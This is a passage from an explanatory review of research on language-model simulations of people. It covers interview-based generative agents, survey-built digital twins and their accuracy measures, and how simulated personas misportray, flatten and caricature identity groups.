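| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

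A rule that ignores all differences between people already scores 75%, so a more informative measure is how much a simulation closes the gap between that rule and people's own consistency. Agents built from the interviews close half of the gap, (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), and adding survey answers raises this to two thirds.

Normalised accuracy can exceed 100%, so a score of 100% doesn't mean a simulation is perfect. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions people give their real view 90% of the time and the opposite answer by mistake the other 10%. Their answers on two occasions will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A simulation that always gave their real view would match 90% of their answers, so its normalised accuracy would be 90% / 82%, or about 110%.

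Park and colleagues calculate the ratio for each participant and then average the ratios, which gives 88% for the interview instead of 87%. The difference can be much larger for other measures. On personality, their best simulation had a correlation of 0.86 with participants' scores, and the participants' retest had a correlation of 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.91, but the average of the individual ratios is 1.00. Someone whose two sets of scores correlate at only 0.5 contributes a ratio of 1.6 if the simulation's correlation with their scores is 0.8, and a few such people can raise the average a lot. The latest version of the paper sensibly puts the raw figures in the main text.

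A revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* also changed the original 85% for the interviews to 83%. The figure probably fell mainly because the researchers had removed 27 survey questions that the interviewer also asked in almost the same form, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. The figure then rose to 88% with Opus 5.5. Papers still cite the original 85%, including *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how adults evaluate Canada's AI strategy.

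### Is an interview worth two hours?

The demographic simulations used age, gender, race, party and political ideology. The self-descriptions were short paragraphs that participants wrote as if introducing themselves to a stranger. The self-descriptions were no more useful than the demographics, and neither did noticeably better than giving everyone the most common answer.

Interviews clearly produced more accurate simulations than both, but a simulation given a person's other GSS answers and personality questionnaire was just as accurate as one given the interview. The questionnaires had an advantage because they often contained questions closely related to the one being predicted. For example, when predicting a person's opinion of sex before marriage, the model was given their opinion of sex between young teenagers. In a test of GPT-4o on 100 participants, removing the whole block of related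 questions lowered accuracy with the questionnaires from 64.3% to 60.2%, while accuracy with the interview was 64.0%. Interviews may therefore be the better choice when researchers don't yet know what they will want to ask.

Researchers who can ask some real people the new question may not need a language model. Park and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, on other participants' answers to each question, using the same kind of questionnaire data. The method matched 72.6% of answers when trained on about 840 people. With 200 people it matched 69.8%, about the same as the agents built from interviews.

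When a public survey has already asked a question, its totals are a better source than the simulations' totals. An average of 7% of the 2022 GSS's answers would have to move from one option to another to match the participants' overall distribution, compared with 11% for the best simulation. But the interviews help predict which individuals will disagree with the majority, which the survey's totals can't do.

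### Personality, games and experiments

A 44-question personality test measured openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The interview-based simulations had a correlation of 0.83 with participants' scores, compared with 0.73 for simulations based on demographics. This measure compares the five scores within each person, so a simulation can score higher by reproducing the typical pattern, such as most people rating themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. The interview-based simulations were considerably worse at predicting how people differed from each other on a single trait, such as extraversion, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.86 when participants retook the test.

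Participants also played five economic games for real money. In one, they received $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger. The amount sent was tripled, and the stranger could return any part of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting participants' choices was 0.28 for agents built from interviews, 0.27 for agents built from demographic facts, and 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on the retest.

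The interviews contained almost no evidence of how a person would play. No transcript stated it, and Opus 5.5 found grounds for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. It seems to have mostly used its default. Participants sent the stranger 68% of their money on average, while the interview-based simulations sent 51%, close to the 50% the model sent when it had no information about the person.

Finally, everyone took part in five published experiments. In one, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, deliberately or by accident, and then chose which tasks to do next. Those who read that it was deliberate were more likely to choose a task about blame. Four of the five experiments produced clear effects among the participants, and the same four produced significant effects in the interview-based simulations.

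But those effects were typically about five times as large as the real ones. In the nursing-home experiment, the simulated effect was 0.93 standard deviations and the real one was 0.41. In an experiment about how upset people expect to be at missing a bonus, the figures were 2.84 and 0.37. A researcher who planned these four studies from the simulated effects would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition when 21 to 145 are needed. Opus 5.5 overestimated effects more than GPT-4o, whose effects were typically 3.3 times too large.

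The first version reported a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real effect sizes. This fell to 0.68 when the researchers corrected a formula error. With Opus 5.5 it is 0.91, but because there are only five experiments, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.99.

### Differences between groups

The revised abstract also stated that the agents reduced differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. The researchers measured this by subtracting the accuracy for the worst-predicted group from that for the best-predicted one. These are the gaps on the GSS, in percentage points:

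| | Political ideology | Race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, demographic facts | 14.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o, interview | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Opus 5.5, demographic facts | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Participants' own consistency | 5.2 | 3.7 |

With GPT-4o, interviews reduced both the ideological and racial gaps. With Opus 5.5, the reduction in the ideological gap could be due to chance, and the racial gap was larger with interviews than without them. The newer model had already halved most of the gaps in the demographic simulations, so there was less to reduce. The ideological gap shrank clearly, to 5.2 points, only when Opus 5.5 had people's survey answers as well as their interviews.

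Interviews raised accuracy for every racial group, but by different amounts, so the racial gap grew. Some groups are harder to predict because their members change their answers more. For example, the interview-based simulations were least accurate for political moderates, whose own answers were the least consistent over two weeks.

### Familiar questions and new situations

Nobody had published these participants' answers, so the model can't have memorised them, which is a strength of the study. However, almost everything it had to predict was an answer to a standard questionnaire, which participants completed in the same round as the interview. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a research programme on AI copies of people's personalities, calls the study the strongest evidence so far that a model can reproduce a particular person, but notes that it is narrow. Nobody, including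 people who knew the participants well, talked to the simulations to see whether they could pass for the participants, and nobody followed the participants long enough to see them change.

People's behavior in a new situation is harder to predict than their opinions. Someone may tell an interviewer that they trust doctors and then refuse a new vaccine because their sister had a bad reaction to it. To test predictions of such behavior, researchers would have to record what participants did months later. The games came closest to measuring behavior, and the interviews didn't improve predictions of how participants played them.

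In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park compares the model to a good friend or therapist who can predict how someone would answer a question. The article also describes plans to use such agents to study how policies affect problems such as climate change and the next pandemic. A good match on the GSS gives little assurance that the agents can predict how people would behave in a pandemic, and tests of digital twins on new questions have produced weaker results.

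### Reruns and extensions

Park and colleagues have tried the interviews on other models. For 50 of the participants, GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) was 5 points more accurate than GPT-4o and did as well as Opus 5.5. The method evidently doesn't depend on one company's model, but these reruns used the same people, so they can't show whether it would work as well for others.

The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the test questions. It matched 75.2% of GSS answers, more than any simulation that used only prompts. It reproduced experimental effects at about the right size, but it had been trained on other people's results from the same experiments. When trained on demographic facts instead, it matched only 62.2% of GSS answers, so most of the improvement depended on detailed information about each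 person.

Other researchers have adapted the approach to data that is cheaper or better suited to their needs. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds digital twins from an existing survey panel on subjects such as employment, family and household equipment, because many companies already hold this kind of data. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) uses interviews about a product category and a brand, and has a small Gemini model answer as each participant.

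### Consent from people who can be simulated

Replacing names doesn't make a two-hour life story anonymous, since a home town, an illness and an unusual job may be enough to identify someone. Park and colleagues spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board. They told participants that the data would be used to simulate how they might behave, that other academics might gain access to it, and that complete anonymity was hard to achieve. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask the researchers to remove their data.

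The consent form also warned that future models might infer more from the data than models could at the time. This has already happened to some extent, as Opus 5.5 predicts people's answers from the 2024 transcripts better than GPT-4o did. Participants can't easily give informed consent to this, because neither they nor the researchers know what a model will be able to infer from the same interview in ten years.

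The first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (2024), set out two levels of access. Any researcher could see combined results on fixed tasks, but seeing individual agents' responses on open tasks required a review. Under the current rules, academics can apply for participants' de-identified survey answers and the simulations' answers to the same questions. The code is public, but the interviews and the simulations built from them are not.

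Stanford HAI reports that Park acknowledged concerns that people's likenesses could be used without permission, including by someone who wants to talk to an AI version of a friend or relative. Commercial use is another concern. Park and two co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and two other authors have financial interests in this field. They collected the data before founding the companies but revised the paper afterwards. Stanford holds the data, and participants consented only to academic research, so a company that wants to use the method has to interview its own participants.

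## Digital twins tested on new questions

The interview-based agents mostly had to predict answers to standard questionnaires. But a company or government that builds digital twins usually wants to ask them questions it hasn't yet asked anyone. In 2025, a group led from Columbia University tested twins on such questions. It first collected a large set of survey answers to build the twins from, then went back to the same people with new studies.

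### A public dataset of 2,058 people

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the first step, which is collecting answers from real people. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans from an online panel answered 500 questions over three rounds. Of these, 279 were about personality, 85 tested reasoning and knowledge, 34 were about economic choices and 14 were about demographics. The other 88 came from 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement and a study of whether people would buy 40 products at various prices. About two weeks after the third round, everyone answered those 88 questions again in a fourth. The four rounds took an average of two hours and 25 minutes in total. The answers are public, unlike the interviews that Park and colleagues collected, so any researcher can build twins from them.

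For the first test, the researchers put each person's other 412 answers into a prompt and had GPT-4.1-mini (2025) predict the 88. The predictions were 71.7% accurate, compared with 59.2% for random guesses. By the same measure, people's repeated answers agreed with their earlier ones 81.7% of the time, so the twins reached about 88% of human consistency.

On yes-or-no questions, a prediction was either right or wrong. On other questions, it could earn partial credit:

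accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. In the main test of the interview-based agents, only an exact match counted, so the raw percentages from the two studies aren't comparable.

Toubia and colleagues tried about a dozen combinations of models, prompts and formats, and all of them scored between 68% and 72%. However, their only baseline was random guessing, which is easy to beat. They did not test the models without any information about the person.

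### Nineteen studies and 164 outcomes

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) added that baseline and asked new questions. Between April and June 2025, they invited the same people back for 19 preregistered studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies covered topics including hiring algorithms, hidden fees, luxury goods, online privacy and the sharing of misinformation. Some repeated published experiments and others were new.

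Each twin's prompt contained about 128,000 characters of the person's answers from the original dataset. It also included instructions for the model, GPT-4.1 (2025), to answer as that person would and to allow for human limitations and biases. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart, in the same experimental condition.

The researchers compared the answers on 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job. They calculated accuracy with the same formula as before, leaving out three outcomes that had no fixed range. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's:

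| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full and demographic twins could easily be due to chance. The full twins did beat the model with no personal information, but only by 1.4 percentage points. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, which carries the news release for the study's publication in *Science Advances*, is therefore right to call the full twins only slightly more accurate than a generic persona.

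The extra information made a clearer difference to the correlation, but at 0.197, the twins' answers still account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Some of that may not come from the personal information. Without any, the model still had a correlation of 0.080, because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question. If one version makes both people and the model more favourable, their answers will correlate even though the model has no information to distinguish one person from another.

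### How 75% accuracy can go with a correlation of 0.2

Suppose six people say how much they would trust an algorithm to judge their job application, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The numbers are invented:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ella | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's answer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Twin's answer | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Distance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

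The average distance is 1.5 points on a scale with a range of 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1.5/6 = 75%. But the correlation is only 0.19. Ana and Finn are almost at opposite ends of the scale, and their twins give the same answer.

The twins score 75% because an answer near the middle of a scale is never very far from anyone's. Answering 5 for everyone would score even higher, at 78%, but it wouldn't show who trusts the algorithm. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of simulated personality questionnaires, also warns that low average errors can mislead. Many of the models it tested stayed close to the answers they would have given for anyone.

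The correlation can also improve without the accuracy improving. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins show who feels less in control. In one of their studies, the full information raised the correlation for this feeling from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

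A company needs a high correlation between customers' answers and their twins' if it wants to send an offer to the most interested tenth of its customers, but not if it only wants to know how customers feel overall. In the study of online privacy, for instance, the twins ranked advertising practices by intrusiveness in much the same order as people did, although each person's ratings had almost no correlation with their twin's.

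The twins' averages were often wrong too, missing the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of about ten people would give an equally good estimate.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five patterns in the twins' errors. They had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so it is more exploratory than the overall scores.

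The twins were too similar to one another, which the researchers call insufficient individuation. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a study of attitudes to redistribution, for example, almost all the twins reported that their father's education had ended with high school. This is a sensible guess for many individual Americans, but it is unrealistic for a whole population.

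Predictions made from weak evidence should vary less than the real answers do, because a forecaster who knows little about someone should guess close to the average. This reduced variation becomes a fault when a researcher treats the predictions as a simulated population and, for example, counts how many people hold an extreme view.

The second distortion is stereotyping. Among both people and twins, conservatives supported regulating hidden fees less than liberals did, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. Across all the studies, the full twins' answers differed from the demographic twins' answers by an average of 13% of the scale, and from those of the people they represented by 25%. Part of the 25% gap is unavoidable because people's answers fluctuate. On the original 88 questions, people's answers differed from their own earlier ones by an average of 18% of the scale.

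The twins were also more accurate for some groups than others, a distortion the researchers call representation bias. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income and for those with moderate political views, but the interview-based agents were least accurate for political moderates. The scoring may explain this difference. Partial credit raises the score of a twin that stays near the middle of the scale, and moderates probably give more answers there. An exact-match score does not have this bias.

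Peng and colleagues list several ideological biases that made the twins more favourable than people towards technology and towards other people. The twins objected less to employers using hiring algorithms and considered targeted advertising less intrusive. They were also more lenient towards donors who gave money to both political parties, whom human participants judged harshly. The pattern is not entirely consistent, because the twins marked down ideas when they learned that a person had come up with them, while human participants marked down ideas that came from an AI.

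In an earlier result from the same panel, about 45% of the people in Twin-2K-500 supported increased deportations, while 74% of their twins opposed them.

The last distortion, hyper-rationality, resembles the hyper-accuracy that Aher and colleagues found in simulated crowds. The twins knew far more than people about the fees companies charge. They also didn't show the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a clearly inferior version of it is added. Peng and colleagues mention that the twins also didn't show the related compromise effect, but neither did the human participants.

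Sometimes the twins behaved less rationally than the people they represented, which is perhaps more worrying. A well-known 2003 study found that more people agree to donate their organs when agreement is the default. The twins showed this effect strongly, but their human counterparts did not. In a newer experiment about green energy, people tended to stay with the default and the twins didn't. After a reminder about accuracy, the twins also became better at avoiding false headlines, as earlier research would predict, while people showed no reliable change. In these cases the model seems to have reproduced published findings instead of predicting what this group of people would do.

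Such errors are hard to correct for by intuition. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, to predict the effects in five of the experiments. The range of their average predictions included the true effect on people in all five experiments, but the effect on twins in only two.

### Other models and fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues reran the studies with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, and with Gemini 3 Pro, then the latest Gemini model. None of them did significantly better with the 500 answers than GPT-4.1. The best result came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero, which raised the correlation to 0.232 and the accuracy to 0.752.

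They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the original survey answers. This didn't help either, and it made the model worse at following instructions on answer format. Centaur, the model trained on millions of choices from psychological experiments, was more accurate than the Llama model it came from but less accurate than GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because Centaur learned to answer one question at a time and never learned to use a persona.

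Fine-tuning had worked well for Park and colleagues, but they had trained their model on other people's answers to the test questions. Peng and colleagues kept all answers to the new questions out of the training data, as anyone using twins in place of a survey would have to.

Zhang and Ma repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, both from 2026. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so the best model only matched GPT-4.1-mini's 2025 result. Neither group tested the strongest models of late 2026, which could do better. Still, the results so far give little reason to expect a better model alone to solve the problem.

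### Why the interview agents looked better

Much of the apparent gap between the Columbia twins' correlation of 0.20 and the interview agents' 85% of human consistency comes from the studies' different measures. The studies also used different questions, personas and models.

The twins' accuracy barely fell when the questions were new. It was 12.6 percentage points above random guessing on the original 88 questions and 11.9 points above it on the 164 new outcomes. The first result sounded more encouraging than the second because Toubia and colleagues divided the twins' accuracy by human consistency, while Peng and colleagues compared it with that of a model given no information about the person.

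Correlations can also measure different things. The interview study's main correlation for personality, 0.83, was calculated across each person's scores, while Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people, one question at a time. When Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds from the same predictions, the correlations within each person were medium to large. But most of those across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

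When people were compared on a single trait, the interview agents' correlation was 0.56, still much higher than 0.20. However, a trait score averages the answers to several questions, which removes much of the random variation in single answers. The interview agents also did not do as well in the economic games.

Accuracy still depends on the questions. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes a test in which models read interviews with 54 people about issues such as universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing. The best model inferred people's current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) did best at predicting their answers about new hypothetical situations, with 68.6%, while people's own answers were 85.7% consistent after two weeks.

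Interviews also helped with the new situations, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.8% to 63.1%. Longer interviews did not reliably improve accuracy further. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the number of interview rounds increased. The models had particular trouble predicting whether a new situation would change someone's mind. On health care, GPT-4o was right about this only 49% of the time, although when it predicted a change, it usually got the direction right.

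To find out how much of the problem came from the personas, Peng and colleagues gave the same personal data to the kind of statistical method that Park and colleagues had used. This method also learns from other participants' answers to each new question. Even with answers from 650 people, its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with people's real answers. The twins matched the method's correlation when it had about 180 people's answers, and its accuracy when it had about 75.

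So the language model was using a fair share of the relevant information in the data, but the data contained fairly little that was relevant to these questions. The 0.29 isn't a hard limit, because 650 people are not many for a method that has to find patterns among hundreds of earlier answers. But it suggests that answers to 279 personality questions may do little to help predict whether someone minds a hidden fee. An interview might do better, but only if the person happened to talk about money.

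Researchers are also trying to make better use of existing data. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) starts from the view that adding more personal information is not enough, and selects which earlier answers should influence each prediction. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts a person's answers into background, ways of making decisions, and preferences. It builds on mixed evidence about shortening personas. On the original questions, a summary lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 71.7% to 68.0%, but on Peng and colleagues' new questions, a summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full record.

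### Whether simulated personalities hang together

Personality questionnaires ask several questions about each trait because single answers are unreliable. People who say they are talkative usually also say they are outgoing, and psychologists treat such a group of related answers as evidence of an underlying trait. They identify these groups with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions whose answers rise and fall together. If simulated answers form different groups, a simulated score for openness may not measure what it measures in people, even if its average is right.

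The HEXACO model of personality has six such groups: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) repeated the kind of experiment behind HEXACO with simulated people and found that ten groups fitted their answers best. Emotionality split into three groups, one of which was tied to gender, and openness split into scholarly, heroic and artistic groups. The answers within each group were reasonably consistent. But the results changed with the language model, and a less diverse set of personas produced no honesty-humility group.

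Simulated personalities can also be tidier than real ones. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, GPT-4 (2023) played real people with known scores on the Big Five, the traits measured in the interview study. The simulated scores agreed closely with the people's own, as expected, since the model was playing people with those profiles. But the simulated answers were more consistent within each trait than the real ones, and the traits were more clearly separated. A plausible reason is that a model told to play an extravert answers every question as an extravert, while a real extravert may love parties but hate speaking in meetings.

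Zhang and Ma found a similar pattern in newer models. Using the Twin-2K-500 data, they checked whether the twins' answers formed the same five groups as people's and whether each question was as strongly tied to its group. Gemma 4 reproduced the five groups whatever information it received about the person, and three other models did so less reliably. None of the models reproduced the strength of the ties, which differed significantly for more than half of the questions and was often greater in the twins' answers than in people's.

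This would mislead a psychologist who used digital twins to develop a new questionnaire. Questions that seem to measure one trait cleanly among twins may measure it only loosely among people, so the questionnaire would look more reliable than it is.

Twins do reproduce some of the relationships between people's answers. In one of the Columbia studies, people who scored high on a scale of consumer minimalism preferred sparsely furnished apartments, and so did their twins. In another, scores on a word-based creativity test predicted how creative people's ideas were, and the same was true for twins. The apartment result is a fairly easy test because the meaning of the words alone suggests the connection. A relationship that nobody would guess from the wording, such as one between minimalism and sleep, would be a harder test.

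## How simulated personas portray identity groups

Many personas are assigned a race, gender, age or disability. Their answers portray that group as well as supplying data about it, and the portrayal can be wrong in ways that an accuracy score does not show. Simulated polls and digital twins are less accurate for some groups than for others, but most of those comparisons used multiple-choice answers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared free-text answers from models and people.

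Researchers recruited 3,200 people online, 200 for each of 16 identities, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. Half of each 200 belonged to the group and answered for themselves, while the other half were outsiders who answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then told four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) to speak from the perspective of a group member, such as a Black woman living in America, and had each model answer each question 100 times.

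One question was what it is like to be such a person in American society today. Two others were about political topics on which the groups tend to differ, such as immigration or gun regulation. Some participants also judged whether messages were offensive or rewrote gloomy messages in a positive way.

### Answering as outsiders imagine

Wang and colleagues use "misportrayal" for answers that resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than its members' own answers. For their main measure, they convert every answer into an embedding, then find the member's answer and the outsider's imitation nearest to each of the model's answers. If the outsiders' imitations are closer on average, the model is misportraying the group. They first removed phrases such as "as a woman" so that such wording wouldn't decide the result, and they repeated the comparison with five other measures.

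With four models and six measures, there were 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. These are the numbers in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders:

| Persona | Life in America | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

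On the political questions, personas of women and of Generation Z also gave answers closer to the outsiders' answers in just over half of the comparisons. This pattern did not appear in the judgements of offensive messages, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person trying to sound blind might well write this, but a blind person with an opinion about immigration has little reason to bring up their eyesight.

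The six measures behind these counts all use the same answers, so the 23 of 24 results are far from independent. For many identities, members and outsiders didn't differ significantly, so it means little that a model is closer to one group. Outsiders and models were also both asked to speak as somebody else, which may explain some of the resemblance between them.

Language models probably wrote some of the answers collected from people. One of the researchers read several sets of 100 answers and estimated that eight of the outsiders writing as women had used a language model, compared with none of the women. For non-binary people, the figures were six outsiders and two members. A few answers written by ChatGPT among the outsiders' would bias a measure based on the nearest answer in the direction the researchers found. They didn't make such estimates for White people or people with impaired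 vision, so it isn't known whether those results have the same problem.

### Too little variety

Flattening means portraying a group as more uniform than its members are. Wang and colleagues measured variety by counting the unusual words and phrases in each answer, by using two measures of the distance between the answers' embeddings, and by counting how many points on a five-point scale the 100 answers covered. One such scale ran from a very easy to a very challenging life in America.

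The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points on the scale. This comparison is a little unfair, because people placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers and may have avoided some of the points. The measures based on wording and embeddings don't have this problem, and they also showed less variety in the models' answers.

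When the models wrote as non-binary people, they often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns, as if all non-binary people had the same experience. One real participant identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

### Where the two faults come from

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training text, starting with the fact that web pages rarely record who wrote them. When a blind woman posts her opinion about immigration, she probably doesn't mention that she is blind, so a model can learn the opinion but not that a blind person held it. The words "blind person" appear mainly in texts about blindness, many of them by sighted people. When a persona prompt contains those words, the model imitates those texts and brings up eyesight even in an answer about immigration.

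The result for White people fits this explanation well. White Americans seldom write about being White, so a text that mentions someone's Whiteness was quite likely written by somebody else. White personas had the highest count in the table, which would not have happened if the models were simply worse at portraying disadvantaged groups.

The researchers attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that actually comes next. They argue that this favours common answers over rare ones. But the usual objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model for neglecting rare answers. Suppose that 70% of a group's texts express one view and 30% another. The average penalty for a model that gives the first view probability *q* is

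penalty = −0.7 ln(*q*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when *q*, the probability the model gives the first view, is exactly 0.7. It rises to 0.93 when *q* is 0.95. A model that had learned its training text perfectly would therefore reproduce the 70 to 30 split when software sampled its answers in the ordinary way.

Such a model could still flatten a group if the texts that mention the group are one-sided. Instruction tuning is another likely cause, since it can teach a model to give one preferred kind of answer. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), instruction-tuned models varied less than people when they judged the same short descriptions 200 times. Base models were more erratic and gave many more invalid answers, so they are no easy solution. All four of Wang and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned, so their study can't separate the causes. One was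 an "uncensored" model whose developer had removed moralising examples from the tuning data. It also flattened groups, so those examples can't be the whole cause.

### Caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) described a similar problem earlier, without comparing models to people. It defines a caricature as a portrayal that makes a group recognisable by exaggerating what is distinctive about it. When GPT-4 (2023) was told to write an online comment about computers and electronics, it wrote about computers as "a person" but about identity and LGBTQ+ activism as a non-binary person.

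To measure this, they first check whether a simple classifier can tell the persona's comments from those of an unspecified person. If it can't, there is no caricature. If it can, they place the comments on a line between words typical of the topic and words typical of the persona, and calculate

exaggeration = (*s* − *t*) / (*p* − *t*)

Here *s* is the position of the persona's comments on the topic, *t* is the position of an unspecified person's comments on the topic, and *p* is the position of the persona's comments when the prompt names no topic. If *t* is −0.2, *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.1, exaggeration is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A score of 0 means the persona's comments are as focused on the topic as an unspecified person's, and a score of 1 means they are no more focused on it than when the prompt names no topic.

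In simulated online forums, the scores were highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. They were also higher for broad subjects such as health than for specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. A specific subject evidently gives the model something to write about besides the persona's identity.

A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. Female personas scored low, but when the prompt gave no topic, one of them said she was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner. A high score also doesn't prove that a portrayal is wrong, because Cheng and colleagues had no comments by real members of these groups to compare it with. Similarly, *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that a non-binary persona moved the political answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash further to the left than a male or female one did, but this may be accurate, since non-binary people may really be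 further left on average. Wang and colleagues' study is more informative because it compared the personas' answers with group members' own.

### Names, randomness and other remedies

A name might work better than an explicit label if labels lead a model to draw on texts by outsiders, because names often appear next to what their owners wrote. Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This usually moved the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real members of these groups, except for Llama 2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White personas, and they are a poor way to convey a disability.

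Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested names more broadly, with five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. They also tried an interview format in which the persona has already stated its race and gender. Both methods made self-descriptions less stereotyped and brought survey answers closer to those of the real groups. The survey result matters because a name could reduce stereotypes merely by giving the model less information about the group, but that alone would not improve the survey answers.

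Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas still had the most stereotyped and least varied self-descriptions. Although the prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of the texts by Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did better than Llama 3.3, which is ten times as large.

Making word choice more random did not fix flattening in GPT-4 at a temperature of 1.4. Temperature, the usual setting for randomness, raises each possible next word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 1.4, a word with a 90% chance against a single alternative falls to about 83%. This makes spelling and grammar more random along with opinions. GPT-4 used as many unusual words as people did only because it was writing nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

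Researchers who only want many different ideas, for example about how people might misuse a new app, don't need identity labels. Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety from personas with invented hobbies and pets, personality types or even star signs. Identity labels also had the unpleasant side effect of making GPT-4 use greetings such as "Hey girl!" when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a White man, which implies that race and gender determine how people talk.

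Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, point out that variety in answers should come from differences between people, not from one person answering at random. They compared their personas with Americans who had answered the same political questions twice, ten days apart, for a study published in 2018 by Alexander Coppock and colleagues. These people changed sides on 8.1% of their answers. Personas played by Qwen3.8 changed sides in 15% to 18% of cases under the usual ways of adding variety, including higher temperature, longer backstories and an instruction to be diverse.

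Their alternative gives every persona a fixed level of interest in politics, a ranking of values and a few issues on which it disagrees with its party. After being statistically adjusted to published poll results, these personas changed sides 7.4% of the time, and their opinions on unrelated issues were about as loosely connected as real people's. The method worked less consistently with GPT-6.1-Sol. The disagreements are also drawn at random, so the simulated group varies more realistically, but no persona holds the views of an actual member.

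### Do newer models flatten less?

In a 2026 study by Bang and colleagues, opinions varied less among simulated members of the same political party than among real ones. The spread was 83% to 91% of the human figure for Qwen3.8, around 60% for Gemma 4 and 41% for GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model they tested. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

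Models from 2025 had the same problem with European personas. *Answering the persona, not the person* matched personas to 14,000 real survey respondents in 28 countries. The facts in the persona accounted for 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers as in people's, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Rerunning the prompts restored only about an eighth of the missing individual variation.

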